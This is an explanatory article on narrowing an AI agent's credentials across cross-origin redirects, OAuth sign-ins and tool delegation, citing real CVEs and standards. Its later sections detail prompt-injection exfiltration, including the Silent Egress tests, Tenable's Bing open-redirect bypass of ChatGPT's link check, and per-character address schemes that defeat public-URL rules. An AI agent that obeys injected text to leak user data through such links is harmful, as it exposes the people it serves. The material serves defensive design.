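# How an AI agent's permissions should narrow when it follows redirects or uses external tools

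## What an agent is allowed to do, and what changes when another party enters

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can fetch web pages, call services and change things on someone's behalf. It usually starts a task with one user's permission and acts through that user's accounts. Many tasks then bring in other parties, as when a web address forwards the agent to a different site, a service sends it elsewhere to sign in, or the agent passes part of the work to another program. The user agreed to the task but may never learn that these parties took part. The agent's developer has to decide how much of the user's permission should still apply at each such step.

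### Who holds the power to act

On its own, a language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the division of labour as a contract. The developer's application sends the model the user's request, along with a list of tools and the inputs each one accepts. The model replies with a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. The model "never runs anything on its own", so ordinary code runs the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and returns the result. The model then either requests another tool or finishes. For a few tools, including web search and web fetch, the code runs on Anthropic's servers instead of the developer's.

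The software around the model, called the harness, holds the agent's credentials, carries out its actions and applies any checks. What it can do depends on its access tokens for particular services, cookies from earlier logins and secret keys, and on where it runs. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that can reach different data on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

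What looks like the action of one actor can involve several. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) identifies up to four: the person who asks, the model that picks the next step, the software that keeps the credentials (the harness), and the service at the other end. For example, when an assistant keeps a small firm's books through a service at ledger.example, the firm's owner asks, the model chooses the next step, and the harness holds a token for the service. ledger.example then receives a request with a valid token, but nothing in it shows whether the owner wanted that particular change.

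It helps to treat permissions, credentials and trust separately, because each can change without the others. Permissions are what the agent may do, credentials are the secrets that prove this to a service, and trust is how much the text the agent gets back may influence what it does next. When a token expires and the harness fetches a new one, the credential changes but the permission does not. The owner can change a permission without affecting the calendar token, for example by switching the sending of invitations from automatic to needing approval, a setting Anthropic offers for each action in its apps. When the agent opens a page written by a stranger, its tokens and settings stay the same, but the model is now working from the stranger's text. Protecting one of these does little to protect the others. Even if the harness never sends the ledger token to a wrong address, a sentence on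 the stranger's page can still prompt a request that uses the token at the right address.

### What a token proves

Many of the credentials an agent uses are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. OAuth is a standard that lets a user allow one application to act on an account at another service without handing over the password. An authorization server, the service that signs users in, issues the token with the user's approval, and the application attaches it to each request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, uses OAuth as its main way of granting access, so agents often handle these tokens. If the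 harness attaches the ledger token to a request to another host, whoever runs that host can act on the firm's books until the token expires or someone revokes it.

A token's scope is the list of actions it allows, such as reading or creating invoices. Its audience is the one service the authorization server issued it for. Each authorization server defines its own scope values. A service that receives a token with too little scope should refuse the request.

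Scopes are coarse. Permission to create payments covers a payment to a thief as well as one to the supplier. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer limit which tools the model can call, but by default none of them checks the values the model fills in against a policy before the call runs. In a demonstration on a mock merchant system, Mellafe Zuvic hard-coded the model's output as a request to move payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's normal code path carried it out. Developers can add the missing check themselves, but in an agent that relies on the defaults, the model in effect authorizes whichever account number it chooses.

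The standard advice, known as least privilege, is to give a program only the permissions its task requires. That is easy to apply to a payroll script, which does the same thing every month. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. An assistant told to sort out a supplier's invoice might need one web page or five services. Permissions broad enough for the whole task are too broad for most of its steps, which is a reason to narrow them as the agent works.

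### Origins and ambient authority

Software must detect that another party has entered before it can narrow an agent's permissions. On the web, it can do this by comparing origins. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), written for the internet's standards body, defines an origin as the scheme, host name and port of an address. Two addresses share an origin only if all three match. Every page on supplier.example, over https and on the usual port, belongs to one origin. The same host over unencrypted http is a different origin, and so is www.supplier.example, or supplier.example on an unusual port.

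An origin includes the scheme because an attacker on the network can alter unencrypted pages, which could then access encrypted ones if http and https shared an origin. It includes the full host name because different hosts under one domain often belong to different people. Barth gives the example of a university where students publish pages on one host and the grading system runs on another. But students whose pages sit in different folders of the same host share an origin. An agent therefore has good reason to suspect that another party has entered when the origin changes, but weaker reason to conclude that none has when it stays the same.

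Browsers also grant access by origin. A script in a page runs with all the access that the page's origin has, wherever the script came from. Barth lists this as a weakness and calls it ambient authority, which means permission that applies automatically to whatever a program does. If an attacker inserts a script into a page on a medical site, the script may be able to read the patient's records. Similarly, an agent has ambient authority over the ledger if its harness adds the ledger token to every request to ledger.example, whatever prompted the request.

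### The compiler and the billing file

The classic account of how such authority goes wrong is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare gave its compiler a licence to write files in the compiler's own directory, SYSX, so that it could record statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user learned the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX, and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the file because the compiler had the licence, and the billing information was lost.

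Hardy spends most of the piece on why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could not refuse names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse the billing file by name, because SYSX held other sensitive files and would come to hold more. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmer wrote it, and became wrong on the day the compiler received its licence. From then on the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the licence and the user who started it, and it had no means of expressing which one a given write should use. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, and soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy's preferred answer was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it at once, so that knowing the name of the billing file would have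 gained the user nothing. (The "capability" in Mellafe Zuvic's title is a looser one and means only that a tool is on the model's menu.)

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using it for a party who lacks it. The bookkeeping assistant fits this description because it has the owner's authority over the ledger and reads text from people who have none.

### Why reading is risky for an agent

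An agent can be tricked by prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or message that the model treats as an instruction although the user did not give it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiting system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed with queries that never let the database engine interpret outside input as a command. No such fix is available inside a language model, because it only predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from all the text so far. David C calls these models an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks the weakness may never go away entirely.

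*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent from the deputy in Hardy's case. With the classic deputy, it is unclear which principal it serves, while with an agent it is unclear what the principal intended, because the user's request and the text of the fetched page are in the same input. The user may not have asked for the page, since some assistants load a preview of any link that comes up in conversation. Tymshare's repair would not work for an agent. A programmer could mark each write in the compiler as belonging to the licence or to the user because each write had a fixed purpose. An agent's requests all come from the same model, so there is no line of code where a programmer could add such a mark.

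Developers train models to trust some sources of instructions more than others. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks them, from most to least trusted, as system, developer, user and tool. Anthropic directs its Claude models to treat instructions inside documents, search results and subagent output as information, not commands. After OpenAI trained a small model on simple conflicts between instructions, the model's score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on one internal test in which a user's instruction contradicts the developer's. The model also got better at resisting instructions injected into tool output.

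The remaining failures matter because attackers can try again. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 200 times at a 0.5% success rate would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 0.5% failure rate is respectable for a filter but too high for the only safeguard between a stranger and a payment system.

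David C therefore puts more weight on limiting what the system can do, and passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is attractive but too blunt to apply as it stands, because an agent needs to keep some authority after reading the text. A supplier has no rights over the firm's ledger, so under this rule an assistant asked to enter the supplier's invoice in the books could no longer do so once it had read the invoice.

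### One errand with three new parties

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to fetch an invoice from supplier.example, put it into the firm's usual layout and enter it in the books. The harness holds its token for ledger.example throughout.

The assistant requests the invoice, and supplier.example replies with a redirect to files.example. This is a cross-origin redirect because the two addresses have different origins. Barth describes redirects as "instructions from remote servers", and harness code often follows them before the model receives anything. If the assistant had to log in to supplier.example, should the harness send the same credentials to files.example? What stops it from sending the ledger token too? And does the owner's permission to visit supplier.example cover any address that supplier.example redirects to, including one inside the firm's own network?

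Next the assistant tries to use an outside formatting tool at format.example, which it reaches through MCP. The tool's server refuses the request because it has no token, and names an authorization server where the assistant can get one. The address of the sign-in page therefore comes from the same party that is requesting the credential. Should the harness accept that address? Which of the owner's secrets may it present there, and at which services should the resulting token work?

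The assistant then hands the invoice text to the formatting tool. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar step. One agent summarises a confidential contract and another formats the summary, but a clause in the contract contains an injected instruction to send the terms elsewhere. The researchers point out that delegation passes on authority as well as data. The formatting agent may be able to reach outside addresses it doesn't need, create a helper with wider access than its own, or keep a working token after the user has cancelled the task. For the invoice, the owner would want to know what the formatting tool receives besides the text, whether it may pass any of this on, and when its access ends.

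When the formatted invoice comes back, the assistant still holds a valid token for the ledger. The text it is about to act on has passed through files.example and format.example, neither of which the owner named. How much of what the assistant does next at ledger.example should be allowed to depend on that text?

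## Which credentials to drop when a web address redirects

When supplier.example redirects the request for the invoice to files.example, the harness has to decide which credentials to send with the second request. Ordinary code makes this decision, usually before the model has received any text, so text on a web page can't influence it. A fixed rule can therefore provide most of the protection a credential needs here. The rule is short, but programmers keep getting it wrong. Between March and May 2026, OpenClaw, an AI assistant, needed fixes for four separate violations of it.

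### What a redirect makes the client send

An HTTP request has a method, an address, headers and sometimes a body. The GET method fetches something, and POST submits something. Headers are named lines of extra information. A bearer token usually travels in the Authorization header, and a login session in the Cookie header. The body holds whatever the client is submitting, such as a completed form or a file.

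A server redirects a client by sending a status code in the 300s and a Location header that contains another address. The client, which for an agent is part of the harness, can then send a new request there. RFC 9110, which specifies HTTP's general rules, allows clients to do this automatically but does not require it. It advises care when the original request would change something, since the user might not want to repeat it at another address.

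Redirect codes 301 and 308 mark a permanent move, 302 and 307 mark a temporary one, and 303 points to a separate page that answers the request indirectly, such as a receipt after a payment form. What the client sends next matters more for security. After 307 or 308, it repeats the original method and body, so a POST containing the firm's bank details arrives complete at the new address. After 303, it sends a GET with no body. After 301 or 302, it may change a POST to a GET, and clients generally do.

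Redirects handle the request method inconsistently because early browsers disagreed about it. HTTP/1.0 originally defined 301 and 302 as keeping the method, to match the software at CERN, where the web began. Some early browsers resent a POST as a POST, while others changed it to a GET. Browsers eventually settled on GET, which is safer when the redirect leads to another site. 307 and 308 were added later so that servers could unambiguously tell clients to keep the original method.

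Clients still differ on whether they keep a request's body after a 301 or 302 redirect. The WHATWG's Fetch standard, which specifies how browsers make requests, turns only a POST into a GET, so a PUT, the method for uploading or replacing a file, keeps its body. The HTTP client in the Go programming language also turns a PUT into a GET, which drops the body. A developer therefore has to check the client as well as the status code to know whether the body will be resent.

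### Why cookies stay behind and headers don't

When a server sets a cookie, the browser records the host it came from and later sends the cookie only to matching destinations. On a redirect, the browser checks its stored cookies, often called the cookie jar, and attaches those that match the new address. A cookie for supplier.example therefore isn't sent to files.example.

A header that the calling program sets doesn't record which service it is for. When the harness adds an Authorization header, the client library receives only a name and a string of characters. If the library copies headers from one request to the next, it sends the token too. Cookies lose their protection in the same way when a program writes the Cookie header itself. According to a comment in Go's source, "we don't know their scope" for such cookies, so the client assumes that they are valid for the host and all its subdomains.

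RFC 9110 recommends that a client following a redirect remove the headers it generated, including Authorization and Cookie, and replace them with values suited to the new request. For headers that the calling program added, it recommends only that the client "consider removing" them where there are security implications. In an agent, the calling program is the harness, which sets the tokens, so the weaker recommendation applies to the headers that matter most.

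The WHATWG rule is firmer and narrower. A browser must delete the Authorization header when a redirect leads to a different origin. It deletes the header from the request itself, so later redirects can't restore it. But the rule covers only Authorization. Anne van Kesteren, an editor of the standard, introduced the idea with a warning that anyone using other headers to carry credentials is "out of luck". *Remove Authorization header upon cross-origin redirect*, the text van Kesteren put up for review in 2022, did not cover those headers.

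### The rule at each hop

A harness that holds several keys under several header names needs something stricter than either standard. Six lines are enough. Before the first request, the harness notes which origin each credential belongs to. Then, each time a server replies with a redirect, it works through the following:

1. Compute the new origin: resolve the Location value against the current address and take the scheme, host and port of the result.
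2. Compare the new origin with the origin that each credential in the request belongs to.
3. If they differ, start from an empty set of headers and copy over only those on a short list of harmless ones, such as Accept and User-Agent.
4. Never restore what an earlier hop dropped, and never add a credential that the first request did not carry.
5. Refuse any redirect from https to http.
6. If the client would resend a body to a different origin, stop and return the decision to the harness.

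The last two lines can end the chain, so the code has to check them before it sends anything. Limiting the number of hops is also sensible, because two servers can redirect to each other forever. The WHATWG sets the limit at 20, and Go sets it at 10.

Under line 4, the supplier's key stays dropped even if a chain leaves supplier.example, passes through another host and comes back. Restoring the key would give no secret away, since the supplier already knows it, but the host in the middle chose the address that the chain came back to. If that address triggers an action, the supplier's service receives a properly authenticated request for something neither the owner nor the model asked for, and the harness has become a confused deputy. The widely used web client curl does restore credentials in this case. Jicea (2025), in *Redirections and port / http-https change*, quoted the code on curl's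 mailing list: at each hop it compares the current host, port and protocol with those of the first request, and if they match it permits the credentials again. Dropping the key for good causes at most a failed request, which the harness can make again deliberately if the address turns out to be needed.

### Failures that a comparison of origins would have caught

The plainest failure was in urllib, a package for making web requests from Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside the browser. (It is unrelated to Python's module of the same name.) According to the security firm SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55553*, urllib followed each redirect by calling its own request function again with the caller's original options. It lacked the check in lines 1 and 2, which compute the new origin and compare it. In a test with six credential headers, all six reached the second host. Six other Node.js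 clients were given the same redirect, and each removed at least one header.

The comparison has to cover the whole origin. CodexBar, a small app that shows people how much of their AI coding allowance they have used, sent browser cookies, bearer tokens and API keys wherever a redirect pointed. OSV's *CVE-2026-49949* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists three kinds of unintended destination: a different host, a different port and a plain http address. Checking only the host name would still have let credentials go to a different port or over an unencrypted connection. Line 2 covers the port because the port is part of the origin.

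The unencrypted connection needs line 5 as well. Going from https to http is a downgrade, meaning a switch to a weaker protocol. Anyone on the network path can read an http request and alter the reply. Dropping the credentials is only a partial fix, because the address itself may contain a secret, such as the short-lived permission that many storage services put in download links. And if the harness accepts an altered reply, the model may enter a forged invoice in the books. Refusing the redirect avoids both problems.

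A flaw in curl shows why line 2 refers to the origin of each credential. Many people keep logins for several hosts in a file called .netrc. According to curl's *token leak with redirect and netrc* (2026), if that file had an entry for the second host, or a default entry, curl sent the second host the bearer token meant for the first after a redirect. Every release from 7.33.0 to 8.18.0 had the flaw. An agent needs to check that the particular token belongs at the new address, because having some login there is not enough.

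Go's client compared domains at each redirect but could still leak the Authorization header on a later one. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-45336* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a chain from a.com to b.com/1 and then to b.com/2. Go correctly dropped the header on the way to b.com/1. The next redirect stayed on b.com, so the client found no change of domain and put the header back. Whoever ran b.com could collect the token by redirecting to another page of the same site. The flaw was easy to introduce because Go builds every new request by copying headers from the first one. The current code sets a marker when a chain first reaches a host it doesn't trust and keeps it set until the chain ends. This follows line 4, which forbids restoring a dropped header.

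Line 6, on request bodies, is also based on a real case. OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own machines, and its guarded function for web requests could resend request bodies when it followed a redirect to another origin. GitLab's *GHSA-qx8j-g322-qj6m* (2026) rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10 and lists version 2026.4.8 as the fix. Removing headers does not protect the body, which in an agent's POST often contains the most sensitive material in the exchange, such as the text of a contract or a password in a sign-in form. Sign-in flows depend on redirects and have additional rules, which a later section covers.

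### Names to remove and names to keep

The same OpenClaw function had already failed in a different way a month earlier. When a redirect changed the origin, it removed only the Authorization, Proxy-Authorization, Cookie and Cookie2 headers and forwarded all others. OSV's *CVE-2026-32913* (2026) describes this flaw, which has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The fuller advisory, OSV's *GHSA-6mgf-v5j7-45cr* (2026), gives X-Api-Key and Private-Token as examples of the forwarded headers.

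A list of headers to remove on a redirect fails because HTTP lets every service invent its own. One service expects its key in X-Api-Key, another in Private-Token, and a third may use a name known only inside the company. The programmer who writes the list would have to know all of these names, including those that don't exist yet. RFC 9110 asks people who define a new header to consider whether clients should remove it on a redirect, but that doesn't help a client written before the header existed.

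The fixes to urllib and curl protect only the headers they name. urllib now removes six headers when the origin changes, including X-Api-Key but not Private-Token, so a harness that sends its key in Private-Token would still send it to the second host. According to its manual (curl, 2026), curl has withheld Authorization since version 7.58.0 and Cookie since 7.64.0, but still sends every other custom header to whichever host the redirect names. The manual warns that "there is no protection" for these other headers, even though almost any header can contain data the user would want to keep from other servers.

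OpenClaw's developers reversed the logic in version 2026.3.7, released on March 8, 2026. The function has since copied only headers from a fixed list to a new origin and dropped the rest. The thirteen headers on the list cover such things as the client's preferred language and file format, the name of the client software, and the conditions under which a cached copy is still valid. The programmer therefore needs to know only a few headers that never contain secrets, rather than every header that might.

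Keeping only named headers also makes ordinary programming mistakes less harmful. According to its documentation, the TypeScript version of Kiota, a Microsoft tool that generates code for calling web services, removed the Authorization and Cookie headers on a cross-origin redirect. But according to OSV's *CVE-2026-49336* (2026), an earlier step had converted all header names to lower case, while the removal step looked for "Authorization" and "Cookie" with capitals. JavaScript treats those as different names, so the step deleted nothing and raised no error. Every version from preview.97 to preview.101 leaked bearer tokens and cookies in its default configuration. If the programmer had made the same mistake with a list of headers to keep, the code would have looked for "Accept", found only "accept" and dropped it, and the worst result would have been a page in the wrong format.

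Sending only the headers on an approved list can break a request after a redirect, because some services need an unusual but harmless header, such as one that gives the version of their interface. A developer can see that failure and fix it by adding one name to the list. With a list of headers to remove, a missing entry causes no visible failure, because the request succeeds even though it sends the key to an unknown server.

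Even a good header list can miss a header that the client adds itself. After each redirect, Go's client adds a Referer header containing the address of the previous request, without any user name and password written into it. If the harness puts an API key elsewhere in that address, as some services require, the next host can read it. OpenClaw's list leaves Referer out, but a developer who builds the same list on top of Go's client has to remove the header separately.

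### One rule and several code paths

OpenClaw's other two flaws of 2026 have more to do with where the program applied the rule than with the rule's wording. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41345* (2026), OpenClaw's media download code forwarded the Authorization header across origins until version 2026.3.31. The guarded function already removed Authorization before the March repair, so the download code evidently wasn't applying that function's rules. Lines 2 and 3 would have stopped the leak if they had run.

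The other flaw was in the code that connects to MCP servers. OpenClaw's operator can configure extra headers for such a server, typically an API key or a label identifying the customer. OSV's *CVE-2026-53840* (2026) records that versions before 2026.5.12 forwarded these headers when the server replied with a cross-origin redirect. According to Corgea's *MCP Streamable HTTP redirects could forward configured custom headers to another origin*, the flaw affected only headers configured for that server, over one of MCP's connection methods, and did not expose unrelated OpenClaw credentials. But the exposed keys were the same custom kind that the March repair had begun to protect elsewhere in the program.

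Fixing the rule in one function therefore didn't fix it in the program. An agent's harness tends to have many routes to the network, because each tool may come with its own client library, with its own default for redirects. It is more reliable to switch off automatic redirects in the libraries and send every request through one function that runs the six lines. Most clients allow this. Go's client can call a function supplied by the programmer before each hop, passing it the upcoming request and all the earlier ones, and that function can end the chain. The browser's fetch function can be set to return an error instead of following a redirect. SecureLayer7 suggests switching off redirects as a stopgap for people who can't upgrade urllib yet.

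### How curl, requests and Go differ

When developers let a library handle redirects, their protection depends on the library. curl treats a request as going to another host if the host name, scheme or port has changed. Supermodel Tools' *should_strip_auth()* reproduces the function that decides this in requests, the usual Python library for web requests. That function also compares all three, with one exception. Go compares only host names and accepts subdomains of the original host. The table shows what each does with an Authorization header that the caller set.

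| Redirect | curl | Python requests | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| example.com to sub.example.com | drops it | drops it | keeps it |
| Same host, different port | drops it | drops it | keeps it |
| Same host, https to http | drops it | drops it | keeps it |
| Same host, http to https, usual ports | drops it | keeps it | keeps it |

The exception in requests covers the last row. According to a comment in the code, the HTTP specification doesn't provide for this exception, and the developers kept it to avoid breaking older programs. It does little harm because the first request already sent the token unencrypted and the second is better protected.

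Go's choices are harder to defend for an agent. Its documentation describes the behaviour as "rather permissive" by modern standards and explains that the code is older than the standards. Keeping a token for subdomains assumes that one party runs them all, which is false in Barth's example of a university that hosts student pages and the grading system under one domain. Go keeps the header on a redirect from example.com to sub.example.com but drops it in the reverse direction. In the third row, Go sends the token over an unencrypted connection, even though it omits the Referer header on any move from https to http.

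Strict rules have also caused problems. Red Hat (2019) tracked two issues in the requests library. The older one, CVE-2018-18074, was that the library kept the Authorization header on a redirect from https to http. The other was a complaint that it now dropped the header by accident, because its check for a changed port was wrong. When a login breaks like this, a developer under pressure may look for a way to turn the protection off, and curl has an option that does so. With that option on, curl sends credentials to every host it is redirected to. A better fix is to store a separate credential for the new origin and deliberately make a new request to it.

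### The invoice over three hops

Suppose supplier.example identifies its customers by a key in the X-Api-Key header. The harness sends a GET request for the invoice over https with that key, an Accept header specifying PDF, and a User-Agent header naming the client. It leaves out the ledger token because it has recorded that token as belonging to ledger.example. If the harness had set the ledger token as a default header for all requests, the supplier would have received it before any redirect.

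The supplier's server replies with 302 and an address on files.example. The next section covers whether the harness should visit that address. If it does, the new origin differs from the one the key belongs to, so the harness starts with an empty set of headers and copies over only Accept and User-Agent, leaving out the key. By default, curl, requests and Go would have sent X-Api-Key to files.example, because none of them treats it as a credential. The download will usually work without the key, since a supplier that keeps its files with another company normally puts any permission the download needs into the link.

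files.example then redirects to a different folder on the same host. Compared with the previous hop nothing has changed, and this is where the old Go client would have restored an Authorization header. The harness copies headers from the request it has just sent, which no longer has the key, so there is nothing to restore.

The third redirect leads to the same file over plain http. The harness stops there and reports that the chain ended at an unencrypted address. It can try the same address over https as a new request without credentials, or the owner can ask the supplier for a working link.

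The third redirect could also have led to ledger.example, for which the harness does hold a valid token. A harness that attaches credentials by destination, as a browser does with cookies, would add the token, so a stranger's server would control how the owner's credentials were used. Under line 4, the harness sends the request without a token, and the ledger can refuse it.

If the supplier's site had required a POST with the firm's customer number and bank details, the client would have dropped those details after a 302 redirect, but a 307 redirect to files.example would have required it to send them again. The harness would stop before resending them and ask the owner, who may know whether the supplier uses files.example for its forms.

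## Checking where a link leads before the agent follows it

Even if the harness has removed the supplier's key and every other credential from its request to files.example, the request can still give away the owner's data, because its address can contain almost any text. The server receives everything after the host name, including any parameters after a question mark. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), websites commonly record the addresses that visitors request, so whoever runs the site can read that text later.

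An attacker can use prompt injection to steal private data through a link. Text on a page gets the model to put something private, such as a customer's name, into an address on the attacker's site and fetch it. The attacker then finds the name in the site's log. The user may not notice, since the request can be for an image in the reply or a link preview. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web fetch tool* warns that publishers may keep any parameters in an address that Claude fetches.

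In security engineering, a sink is any place where a program can send or write data. An agent that is allowed to open any link can use any public web server as a sink.

### How often a page made an agent leak

In *Silent Egress*, Lan and colleagues measured this kind of leak on their own test system. They put a secret in the context of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and asked it to summarise a page containing an instruction to send the secret to the researchers' server. They varied where the instruction appeared (title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

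In 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%, the agent sent at least one request to the researchers' server (the paper's abstract gives about 0.89). It never did so in 120 control runs with harmless pages. Redirects on the way to the page made almost no difference, but asking for the secret in pieces lowered the rate, since each extra step gave the model another chance to fail. The agent contacted the server in 238 of the 240 single-request runs and in 185 of the 240 runs that asked for the secret in pieces. It is less clear how much of the secret arrived in the latter runs. The paper reports that some of it appeared in the first request in 26% of them and within the first three requests in 16%, but these figures can't both be right, because the first three requests include the first.

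In 95% of the successful attacks, the assistant's final answer looked harmless, so checking only the answer would have missed nearly all of them.

The researchers then tested each defence in 30 runs of one combination, with the instruction in the page body, no redirects and a single request. The table gives the results.

| Defence | Model tried to send data | Request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
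| Security rule in the system prompt | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking the page's text as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Security rule and tags | 17 | 17 |
| List of allowed sites | 30 | 0 |
| "Redirect detection" | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0 | 0 |
| All of these together | 0 | 0 |

The first four rows depend on the model's cooperation, and more than half of the attacks succeeded even with both prompt-level defences in place. With the site list, the model still tried to send the data in every run, but ordinary code refused the request each time.

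The other rows are weaker evidence. "Redirect detection" was a filter that blocked numeric addresses, certain domain endings and paths containing words such as "collect", without following any redirects. The attack sent its data to a path named "collect", so an attacker could get past that part of the filter by choosing another word. Lan and colleagues recommend analysing redirect chains, but none of these tests did so. The last three rows have a different problem. A filter that inspects a request after the model has written it should not change what the model writes, yet the number of attempts fell from 30 to 7 and then to 0. The researchers suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when a filter is active, but they don't explain how the model would detect the filter.

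An experiment on a small model with a secret in plain view can show that a leak is possible and that a check outside the model can stop a request the model has already generated, but it can't show how often deployed products leak. Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because their injected instructions were simple, but they also describe the set-up as favourable to the attacker, with a minimal system prompt and unfiltered page text. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that a model leaked in up to 100% of trials through the developer API but in none of 48 through ChatGPT. The researchers do not claim to know which part of the product made the difference.

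The same work shows why a rule in the prompt is a poor substitute for a check in code. A policy that forbade revealing the secret "in any form" cut leaks from 31.9% to zero, but leaks rose to 48.8% under a policy that named specific behaviours without that phrase.

### Why a list of trusted sites fails

In *Silent Egress*, the attacker's domain was not on the site list. A more careful attacker would start from a listed domain. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, and an open redirect is a page that forwards them to any address named in the request. If the harness checks only the first address, it approves the trusted site, and its web client then follows the redirect to the attacker. The first address can carry private text as part of the redirect destination.

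The security company Tenable found a hole of this kind in ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT displayed most links or loaded images from them, it ran them through a check named url_safe. According to Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025), bing.com addresses always passed. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, links to each result through a fixed bing.com address that forwards to the site, so every site in Bing's index had an address that ChatGPT accepted. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* calls this "an open redirect as a service". Tenable reported the hole to OpenAI in December 2024 and was still asking for an update in March 2025.

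Bing's links are fixed, so the researchers could not add private text to them. Instead, they got Bing to index one page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT could then spell out a word by displaying the links for its letters in order, and each page recorded a visit. This leaked private data even though none of the links contained it.

Lan and colleagues point out that a trusted domain can leak data even without a redirect, for example if an attacker has taken over one of its subdomains. The security researcher Johann Rehberger also got past ChatGPT's link check. According to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, anyone who wrote a web page or PDF that a user asked ChatGPT to process could then collect anything in the model's context, including the user's past chats.

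Shortening the site list closes some of these gaps but causes more warnings. OpenAI gives this as a second reason for abandoning site lists, since people who see frequent false alarms learn to click through them.

### OpenAI's rule for public addresses

OpenAI's safeguard, which it described in January 2026, checks whether the exact address was already public. It works as follows:

1. A crawler scans public web pages, as a search engine's does, and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts.
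2. When the agent is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's record.
3. If it finds a match, the agent loads the address.
4. If it finds none, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user and waits for consent.

An address the model has just composed from the firm's account number will almost certainly not be in the record. The check doesn't depend on the site's reputation, so an unknown blog can pass while an unrecorded address on a famous site fails. Chrome's browsing agent uses a similar check, which a later section covers.

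The crawler has to be independent of users because private links easily become public. In *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,094,475 addresses from web archives, text-sharing sites and services that scan links for malware. Email providers often forward suspicious links to such scanners, which may then publish them in reports. The researchers' software flagged 12,331 addresses as potential leaks, and in most categories 10% to 15% of the flagged addresses they checked by hand were false alarms. Their finds included 26 live password-reset links and 83 API keys. OpenAI claims only that a public address is much less likely to contain the user's private data. Loading a public address gives the site little information that wasn't already on the web, but the address may still give access to somebody's account.

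The fourth step depends on the user. Lan and colleagues doubt that people can judge a request that an attacker has disguised as a routine connection test. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) partly answers this doubt by describing the warning as showing the user the information that would leave the conversation. An owner who sees the firm's account number in that warning has something concrete to refuse, but people may not read such warnings closely.

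OpenAI uses redirects to explain why site lists fail, but its January post doesn't cover what happens when a recorded address redirects. Exact matching still removes much of the danger, because to leak private text through an open redirect, the model has to put that text into the first address, which then no longer matches the record. But a site can change where a page redirects after the crawler has visited it, so a match on the first address doesn't show where the agent will end up.

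### What an attacker can learn from the choice of address

Tenable's alphabet also gets around the public-address rule. OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper on the rule, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, according to Rehberger's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on Embrace The Red. An attacker needs 36 pages in the crawler's record, one for each letter and digit, and a site of moderate size may already have that many. The attacker then uses injected text to tell the model which page stands for which character.

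A request that picks one of N addresses can leak up to log₂ N bits, or about 5.2 bits for 36 addresses. Leaking a 16-digit account number takes 16 requests with ten pages, one per digit, but only four with 10,000 pages, one for each possible group of four digits. Rehberger expects that attackers could expand the set of addresses to thousands.

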